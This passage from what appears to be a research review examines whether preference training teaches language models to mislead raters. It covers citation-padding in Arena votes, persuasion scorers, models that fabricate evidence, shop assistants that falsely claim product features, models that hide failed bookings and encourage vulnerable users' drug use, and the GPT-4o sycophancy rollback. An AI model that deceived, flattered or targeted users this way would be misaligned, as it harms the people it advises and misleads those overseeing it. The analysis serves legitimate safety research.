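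A model's overconfidence is weaker evidence of raters' tastes, because training without raters can also cause it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards for small models solving mathematics problems. Rewarding correctness alone left the models overconfident, as we would expect, since a wrong answer gets the same reward however certain the model claims to be. Models were well calibrated when the reward included the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong).

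### Length, formatting and citations

Voters on public leaderboards also respond to how an answer looks. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) studied 12,652 votes from a section of Chatbot Arena where all the models could search the web. It fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes, with a strength for each model and a weight for each difference between the two answers in features such as length and number of citations.

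Longer answers won more often. Length had a weight of 0.334, so a one-unit difference on the study's normalised scale would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 58%. The weight was less than half as large for simple factual questions, where extra length is less likely to be useful. Voters also favoured answers with more citations.

For about 800 conversations, an AI system then checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so either kind would raise an even chance of winning the vote to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some irrelevant citations linked to pages on a related topic, while others accompanied a claim that differed subtly from what the page said. A voter who did not open the link could easily miss the mismatch.

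The result suggests that a citation can win approval even when it is irrelevant, a weakness that a model could learn to exploit. But the evidence is correlational. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have covered more ground, and voters may have liked them for that. A controlled test would take one answer, replace its supporting citations with irrelevant ones, and see whether the votes changed. The votes were also not random. In a sample of 100 comparisons, experts agreed with voters 68% of the time, excluding ties.

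Chatbot Arena uses the same formula to adjust its main leaderboard for style. The features are length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The fitted weights account for each feature's average advantage, so the remaining strengths compare models as if they wrote in the same style. This reduces the reward for padding, but it also removes credit for useful length. It cannot correct for a false answer that wins votes for some other reason.

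In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and cited the high Arena rank of an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick. The version it released was different, and ranked much lower when Arena's operators later added it. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the submitted model to appeal to voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions. The case suggests that customising a model for conversation can raise its rank considerably, but one cannot tell from the votes whether the customised version also gave more wrong answers.

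### A scorer built to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a reward model to find persuasive answers, unlike the reward models above. It was part of a study with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed a political issue with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and stated how far they agreed with that position before and after the conversation.

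The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive, a form of best-of-N sampling. For two Llama models that had received only general training in conversation, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. For commercial models, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies varied less, so choosing among them made less difference.

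Other methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence increased the average shift in opinion from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than any other instruction did. But with that instruction, only 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two versions differed in their post-training, which OpenAI has not described in enough detail to show whether human ratings caused these changes.

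False claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion instead increased by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would produce 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 and 16.0% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

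Training the Llama models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations did not fit the pattern, as it raised their accuracy by 4.89 points without making them significantly more persuasive. Giving models personal information about the participant increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, even though profiles made models much more agreeable in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests.

The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) suggests, based on the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy, that optimising for persuasion could undermine truthfulness. The experiments support this for a scorer that predicts whether a reply will change someone's opinion. Ordinary raters instead judge which of two outputs is better, and the outputs usually come from models that have not been told to argue for one side. A rater may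 well mark down a one-sided reply that would have changed their mind.

The two kinds of scoring may still favour some of the same features. The persuasion scorer led the Llama models to make more claims, and voters in Miroyan and colleagues' study preferred longer answers with more citations, including irrelevant ones. A reward model trained on such votes could push a language model to make more claims without anyone aiming to persuade. How much this would reduce accuracy depends on whether the added claims are true, which the votes do not measure.

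## Does training on preferences make a model better at misleading raters?

Raters and reward models score outputs somewhat higher for length, stated confidence and even irrelevant citations. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on these preferences makes a model's mistakes more convincing, using raters who did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. They reported a large effect, but other researchers later found problems in the training code that put part of the result in doubt.

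### Two tasks with an answer key

One task used QuALITY, a dataset of reading comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that models read and write). Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. The other task was the programming task described earlier, which used problems from a dataset called APPS.

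Both models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. For reading, Llama 2 first learned to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, DeepSeek-Coder learned to imitate 2,148 reference solutions. These were the starting models. The researchers then trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, against three different rewards:

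- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers and their arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 preference comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, the model earned the reward described earlier, for passing the two easiest tests.

The final ratings came from 35 Upwork raters, who had three minutes for each reading answer, and ten students, who judged the programs. The researchers had hired 45 and 20 people respectively, but dropped those who cheated, were careless or agreed blindly with the model during a trial round. The remaining raters were probably more careful than many of the people whose votes train reward models.

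Raters judged outputs from both versions on 250 questions per task, and no rater saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that each output was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

### Approval rose and accuracy hardly changed

After training, raters approved more of the outputs in all three cases, but correctness barely improved.

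| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The error rate counts both wrong outputs that raters approved and correct outputs that they did not. If correctness had stayed exactly level, we could calculate from the table how much each contributed. With the task-specific reward, the error rate rose by 15.6 points and approval by 6.0, so wrongly approved outputs would have risen by 10.8 points and wrongly rejected ones by 4.8 (the two add up to 15.6 and differ by 6.0). With the other two rewards, the same calculation attributes almost all of the increase to wrongly approved outputs. Training on the task-specific reward therefore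 seems to have also made correct answers harder to recognise, which greater persuasiveness alone would not explain.

The sampling method implies that each comparison of false positive rates uses roughly 100 questions that both versions got wrong, so the differences of 18 to 24 points would have a standard error of about 7 points. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. The error rate also rose for most raters (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the Chatbot Arena reward and 90% in programming), so the differences did not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the weakest statistically, because it depends on ten people and its p-value of 0.049 is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05.

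Raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained models. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They were also more confident when they were wrong. In reading, they gave more of the wrong answers a confidence of 100%. In programming, the increase was mainly at 75%, perhaps because the students knew how easy it is to miss a bug.

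### How the wrong outputs won approval

Both versions of the reading model fabricated evidence. The starting model's fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer, while the trained model's usually supported its answer. On a question about what would happen if money were redirected towards open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with made-up statistics on the benefits to national economies. A rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

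The trained model also argued more consistently. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model's errors about cause and effect were subtler. It could also support a wrong answer with real fragments of the passage that seemed to back it up, so a rater who checked the quotation would find it in the text.

In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters found them harder to follow and relied more on their tests. And they were less likely to fail obviously in unusual cases, such as by reading past the end of a list, which raters often looked for first.

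Raters may have approved some of these programs because they were closer to being right. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 27% of the supplied tests and the starting model's passed none. But on another, the trained model's program passed only 33%, compared with 58% for the starting model's. The rater spotted a missing condition in the starting model's program because its structure was clear. The trained model's program was harder to read but passed all three of the rater's own tests, and the rater approved it.

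### A control trained on correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every supplied test. Human raters then judged these models on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards. Practice at the task alone therefore does not explain the main result.

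The reading control is less informative than it first appears because it changed two things. Its reward depended only on the chosen option, so it did not train the model to argue well. The model's explanations remained unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. A better control would have rewarded good arguments for correct answers and penalised them for wrong ones.

The programming control is stronger because the program is the whole output, so both rewards scored the same thing and differed only in the strictness of their tests. Raters became more confident and better calibrated when judging the model trained on all the tests.

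The researchers also tried to detect misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at detecting flawed programs written by a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write insecure code when a certain trigger appeared. On the model trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than chance. One possible explanation is that the model had learned a habit of writing plausible programs, with no internal sign that separated misleading outputs from honest ones. But the probe may also have been built to detect the wrong sign.

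### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment. They reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models had learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

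With two options, a model that always picks the same letter is right about half the time. Accuracy in the original experiment fell from about 52% to about 50%, so neither version did much better than guessing.

This happened because the training code cut every story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 can process 4,096. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all. It scored the argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

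In most cases, then, the language model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could improve little except the argument's plausibility. Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper does not mention these limits. An appendix omits the story from its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. A reader could hardly have worked out from the appendix what each model received.

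The problems were milder in programming. The code cut off about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense programs, since any that ran over would be incomplete and fail, and this could explain some of the loss of readability.

### What happened after the repairs

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three cases, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also told the model to reason before choosing an option, instead of choosing first and then arguing as the original model had. Their new instructions for the reward model distinguished quotations that matched the story from those that did not.

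Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training when the model had the relevant text and the scorer could check it. Under these conditions, giving correct answers was a good way to earn a high score.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers went back to the shortened stories and again withheld the story from the reward model, but kept the new model and new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they found no reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling as the score rises. The missing text explains why the model could not improve, but not why accuracy fell in the original setup. Either the newer model or the new instructions removed that pattern. The researchers did not test the two separately, partly because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

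In their own summary, they go further and attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, yet the pattern disappeared in a run where the information was still missing. They also conclude that the original result is fragile because it did not hold with a different model and prompts, which is a safer claim.

The repaired experiment also omits the most important measurement, how often human raters would approve the model's wrong answers, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing than before when it is wrong. They rely on the original paper's argument that a model must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, but they tested for such exploitation by looking for a fall in overall accuracy. That test would miss a model that became more accurate while making its remaining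 mistakes harder to detect.

### The reply from the original researchers

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regard the reward models' flaws as part of the design, because real human evaluation also involves limited information and truncation. A reward model without the text was meant to imitate people who lack the time to check every answer against a long text. The first author added that the human judges who supplied the task-specific ratings in the earlier study had not seen the whole story either.

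The original researchers replied that popular training software routinely truncates text. Many companies may lack the computing power to train on long texts, even if the largest developers have it. The researchers also pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

The argument about limited information has some merit. Reward models often have to score claims they cannot verify, and Lang and colleagues had already shown in theory that hidden information can make concealment advantageous. But the judges in the earlier study had help that this reward model lacked, such as a debate between opposing sides and a tool that showed which quotations were genuine.

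Truncating the text is harder to defend than using raters who know too little, which many pipelines do. A developer who wants correct answers would not knowingly train a model on questions about text it cannot see. The length limit was also far below what Llama 2 could handle.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as unintended. The original researchers did not ask for misleading arguments, so the behaviour was unintended in that sense. But they had claimed to study ordinary training rather than rewards designed to be gamed. A reward model that is not given the story is close to a reward of that kind, even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

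Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They question how much it happens in ordinary RLHF with annotators.

### Which findings survive?

The critique gives no reason to doubt the human measurements on the reading task. Raters had the passage in front of them, and they approved far more of the wrong answers from the trained models than from the starting model. But the critique does undermine the claim that standard RLHF caused this increase.

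We can still conclude, more narrowly, that training on approval can teach a model to argue better for a guess when the model cannot find the answer and its scorer cannot check it. This meets the definition of learned exploitation, because polished arguments won approval whether or not the answer was right. Similar conditions could arise in practice, for example when a user asks about a private document or an obscure fact that is missing from the reward model's input. But they would apply to only some prompts rather than nearly all, so the increases of about 24 points are a poor guide to what ordinary training does. The same doubts apply to the task-specific reward. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that case, but its reward model was never given the stories either, even in its own training.

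More of the programming result holds up. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the effect. The control presumably worked under the same length limits but misled raters much less, so the limits are less likely to explain the whole difference.

In the programming experiment, the reward came from a rule that imitated raters rather than from a model of their preferences. The language model learned to write programs that pass easy tests, and raters who wrote easy tests approved the faulty ones. This behaviour took advantage of how those raters checked programs and had little to do with rhetoric. Better tests would probably remove much of the problem, whereas a convincing false argument might survive a more careful reading.

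As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human study with a repaired pipeline or a much larger model. Such a study would have to give the model and its scorer the information they need, train one version on preferences and another on correctness, and measure how often people approve each version's remaining errors.

### A shop assistant that learned to say yes

A separate study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), avoids one of these problems by giving the model the facts it needs. It examines assistants that advise customers in a simulated online shop. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true, which differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it.

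The customer chooses between three products and can see only their prices. The assistant also has a table of features, so the customer has to ask, for example, whether a television has an OLED display. The same group had trained the models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, for *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). No people rated the outputs during that training. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer and picked the better of two conversations before seeing whether the purchase met its needs. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training.

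They also scored each outcome by how well it served the customer. Buying something without the required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. During training with PPO, the simulated customers' satisfaction with Llama 2 rose steadily while their average score fell, eventually below the 0 they would have scored by buying nothing.

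*Machine Bullshit* used three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. Depending on the version, the assistant's product data showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or did not specify. Another language model then recorded whether the assistant's reply claimed that the product had the feature. The table gives the share of replies that did.

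| What the assistant's information said | Llama 2, before and after | Llama 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 76.5% to 94.5% | 87.5% to 97.8% |
| Not specified | 22.3% to 79.1% | 20.9% to 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 18.8% to 70.9% | 11.8% to 67.9% |

Both models learned to tell customers that a product had the feature. If the three situations were equally common, Llama 3's claims that a product had the feature would have matched the information it had 73% of the time before training but only 39% afterwards, so the customer would still get a definite answer, but a much less reliable one.

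The result for absent features is the most telling because the correct answer was in the assistant's instructions, yet after training the assistant contradicted it about two-thirds of the time. The reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, usually lacked the text it needed and could do little more than guess.

### Did the models lose track of the truth?

A false claim could mean that training had damaged the model's ability to read the table. To check this, Liang and colleagues put the same question to the model in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave to the feature being present. They then compared this probability with what the model told the customer, using a measure they call the Bullshit Index:

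index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's internal probability and its claim (1 for yes, 0 for no). An honest model has a correlation near 1 and an index near 0. A model that consistently lies has a correlation near −1 but also an index near 0, because its claims depend on its internal probability. The index approaches 1 when the claims don't depend on that probability.

After training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained model made many more positive claims, even when it internally assigned them a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

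The index describes a pattern without identifying its cause. An assistant that told every customer yes would have an index of 1, whether it did so out of simple habit or as a tactic for making sales. The measurement also assumes that a probability from a multiple-choice question reflects the information the model uses in conversation, which is hard to confirm.

### Misleading without stating a falsehood

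A model can also mislead with true statements. Liang and colleagues looked for four forms of bullshit. Empty rhetoric is fluent language without substance, and weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say". Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence. Paltering uses true statements to create a false impression, as when an adviser praises an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.

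An AI judge, o3-mini, labelled the outputs. Liang and colleagues report that, in the shop, training increased paltering by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. The increases were much smaller outside the setting the models had trained in. They ranged from about 8% to 10% on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, and from about 4% to 10% on political questions.

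Paltering also became more harmful to customers. With the other three forms held constant, a reply that contained it lowered the value of the customer's purchase by 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, on a scale from −1 to 1. Unverified claims were about as harmful after training (0.53) as before (0.58). If these estimates are right, a check for outright falsehoods would miss paltering, the form that did the most damage.

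The labels are less reliable than the counts of false claims about features. When Liang and colleagues asked people to apply the same categories, agreement was very low, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority of people in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of them agreed, but the majority view is a weak standard when people barely agree. Some categories also include legitimate caution. For example, "it could be argued" counts as a weasel word, though it may be accurate in an answer about a disputed political question.

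### How far does the shop result carry?

The experiment's setup favoured false promises. The customer could not see any feature and rated the conversation before learning what they had bought, so an invented feature could only help the assistant's rating. Real shoppers can read a product page, return a purchase or leave a bad review. A simulated customer may be more trusting than a person, or less so, and *Machine Bullshit* does not measure how often real raters would have accepted the trained models' false claims. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of reward makes a model less truthful, but weaker evidence that the model would mislead human raters.

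In *RLHS*, the models trained on immediate satisfaction, using only shop conversations, also did worse than their starting versions on benchmarks of truthfulness, hallucination and related problems. Training on one narrow kind of approval may therefore affect a model's honesty elsewhere, though the smaller increases on BullshitEval suggest that the effect is weaker on tasks less like those used in training.

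Liang and colleagues also tested larger commercial models, but did not compare them with versions from before preference training. On BullshitEval scenarios in which a product had a known weakness, GPT-4o had an index of 0.987 and GPT-4o-mini had an index of 0.952. These high values are difficult to interpret. Because every scenario had a weakness, the models' internal probabilities may have varied little, which tends to lower the correlation and so raise the index.

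Instructions alone can also make these models more misleading. When the researchers told the models to serve both the user and a company with conflicting interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the models to reason before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to mislead). A commercial assistant's misleading answer may therefore result as much from the company's instructions as from the ratings used to train the model.

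## Do models learn to single out people whose approval can be won by manipulation?

The simulated shop assistant learned to promise features to most customers, whoever they were. The strongest of the three claims, targeted manipulation, is that a model misleads the people who seem likely to fall for it and is honest with the rest. Williams and colleagues tested this by training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward bad advice.

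### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that was already safety-trained. In most settings, the same model also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Each round, they collected new conversations and treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which, unlike DPO, learns from single outputs marked good or bad. The updated model produced the next round's conversations, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

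Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four settings. In the first runs, every user was "gameable", meaning harmful tactics could win their approval.

In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft, and gave higher ratings to replies that supported it. The trained model encouraged them. When one simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, the model called the plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the stock so nobody would notice.

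In the booking setting, users asked the model to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool failed and the users did not see the error. Replies that mentioned the error tended to get poor ratings. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the plan (for example, by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather), or to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

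Users in the third setting were undecided about doing something risky for the first time, such as smoking or playing online bingo for money. A second model estimated from the conversation how likely they were to go ahead. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained model left out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk.

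In the last setting, politics, the starting model already tended to agree with users' opinions, and after training it agreed strongly with even the most extreme ones.

Before training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training, even though the method could only reinforce replies the model happened to produce by chance. Problematic behaviour also increased significantly in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

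### Two users in a hundred

Many people who talk to a therapist, or to a chatbot acting as one, would rather hear a hard truth than have a bad habit approved. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. In conversations about overspending, for instance, gameable users wanted the model to affirm their decision to overspend, while the others wanted it to tell them not to.

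With each message, the model received a short profile of the user, like the notes that some chatbots keep from earlier conversations. Gameable users had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other profiles described people who made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority. An invented example shows why such a small minority can be enough. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and caution 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and caution 8. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that cautions everyone gets an average rating of 7.90, while one that encourages only the gameable users gets 8.02.

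| What the model does | 2% of users gameable | 50% of users gameable |
|---|---|---|
| Cautions everyone | 7.90 | 5.50 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 | 5.50 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 8.02 | 8.50 |

When 2% of users are gameable, targeting them raises the average score by only 0.12, which a developer watching overall satisfaction might never notice. But the exact solution to RLHF treats each prompt separately, and encouragement scores six points higher than caution whenever the prompt comes from a gameable user. The incentive to target these users therefore remains however rare they are, though a model learns the difference more slowly when it sees fewer examples.

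The result also holds when the request stays the same and the signs of who is rating change. In one comparison, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a small amount to get through the week. A model trained with 10% gameable users told him to take it when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the same model told him not to and suggested exercise or meditation.

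### How did the model tell people apart?

A profile that describes someone as gullible is an unusually obvious clue, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues, this time with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users.

When the researchers removed the profiles but left fairly clear hints in the users' messages, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the hints were faint, it struggled to distinguish users after one message but had no trouble after two. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, so its imperfect targeting harmed many people whose approval it could not win.

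In the strangest version, the user profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users by colour preference faster than it had learned to target them by signs of gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful, so that it tries harmful replies less often. The colour result also shows that a model can target people without any notion of vulnerability.

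The equal mixture made this easier. With the invented ratings above, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half of all users are gameable, any clue that is more common among them is enough to meet that condition. When 2% are, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The explicit profiles could easily be that informative, but a real person's passing remark rarely would be. The 2% result therefore depends more than the others on how obvious the clues are.

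### What the written reasoning showed

The researchers also asked the model trained with 10% gameable users to write private reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. The instructions told it to state a goal, justify it, and keep questioning the justification until it reached the root of its motivation.

The model's reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. It often included a plan to persuade or deceive the user for their own supposed benefit, and in rare cases it mentioned exploiting the user's weaknesses without claiming that this would help them. Yet when the researchers asked the model in general terms whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, its answer was no.

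Reasoning before answering rarely prevented the harm. In one deliberately absurd profile, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user. The model advised against the drug in one of 20 attempts, the only time in the analysis that reasoning changed its decision. In another attempt, it reversed the facts and claimed that the doctors expected the user to die without the drug. Williams and colleagues call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of building arguments for what they already want to do.

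The written reasoning would be evidence of intent to manipulate if it reflected how the model chose its replies. The researchers don't claim that it does, because earlier work found that a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Their instructions also required the model to name a motive. A model that had only acquired a habit of encouraging people with certain profiles might produce similar text when asked to explain itself.

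### Why safety data and filtering helped only partly

The researchers tried continuing safety training alongside training on user ratings, by mixing in examples from HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset of human preferences. This did little to prevent harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. A likely reason is that general examples of good conduct don't cover the particular prompts on which harmful replies earned high ratings.

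The safety data improved the models' scores on public tests, which could give a developer false confidence. These tests, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language, were poor at detecting the problem anyway. Training on gameable users often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the starting model. If a model has learned to respond to certain clues, a test that lacks them will not reveal the behaviour they trigger.

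The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a simple yes-or-no question, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict threshold. They also tried using the discarded conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

Filtering with a judge failed in two ways. In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking and advice on actions, the judge missed the subtler cases. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. This happened even though the judge was given the failed tool calls and its instructions listed hiding errors as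 an example of deception.

The filter removed only what the judge recognised, and training still reinforced the remaining replies that won user approval. The switch from lying to discouragement came from further training, and ordinary selection among the permitted replies can explain it without assuming that the model wanted approval and found another way to get it.

### How realistic were the users?

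The most serious objection is that the researchers wrote much of the result into the experiment. They instructed the gameable therapy users to want approval for harmful choices, and all the simulated therapy users to hate replies that refused to engage. In the booking setting, they told the model that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one, and told the simulated raters that users don't like errors. Given the resulting ratings, a successful training method was bound to find harmful replies eventually. It was less obvious that it would find them within a few rounds, starting from a safety-trained model, or confine them to a small group of users.

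Williams and colleagues accept that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that reliably lead to good experiences. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. They argue that because targeting worked with 2% of users, the result matters as long as a small minority of real people reward bad advice. Some people like to have their views confirmed, some rate a reply before its consequences appear, some can't see what the system did, and a few may want to teach it bad behaviour.

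They also explain that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that the problem isn't confined to simulations. That study is now weaker evidence because of the flaws in its training code, and it never tested whether a model treats different raters differently.

The researchers also note that, when they were writing, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things had occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This fits their account, but those platforms offered companionship and may have attracted more people in distress.

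### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a company trains a chatbot partly on user ratings. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

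The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI thought the user ratings had probably amplified the sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

Tests before release gave mixed results. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a live comparison between versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. Nobody had asked the testers to look specifically for sycophancy, and the evaluations required before release did not measure it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

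By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

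The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The company made these commitments within days of the failure, and they aren't evidence of how well the new process works.

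The incident best supports the weakest claim, overrating by selection, because users' approval helped to select a version that OpenAI soon judged worse than the one it replaced. Learned exploitation is also plausible, since OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, which could favour agreement whether or not the user was right. However, several things changed at once, and OpenAI published neither an experiment that removed only this reward nor a measurement of how often users believed false answers.

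Nothing in OpenAI's account shows targeted manipulation. The flattery seems to have been widespread, and OpenAI did not report whether it was worse for people who were easier to sway. The account comes closest when it says that OpenAI had seen cases in which remembered information about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

### Why users may be easier to target than annotators

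A model can target someone only if it has information about them when it replies. Users supply this information through their messages, and sometimes through a stored profile, and then rate the reply themselves. When a paid annotator compares two answers to somebody else's question, the prompt usually contains nothing about the annotator. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model trained on such comparisons can learn tactics that work on annotators in general, but it can't adapt to the weaknesses of a particular one.

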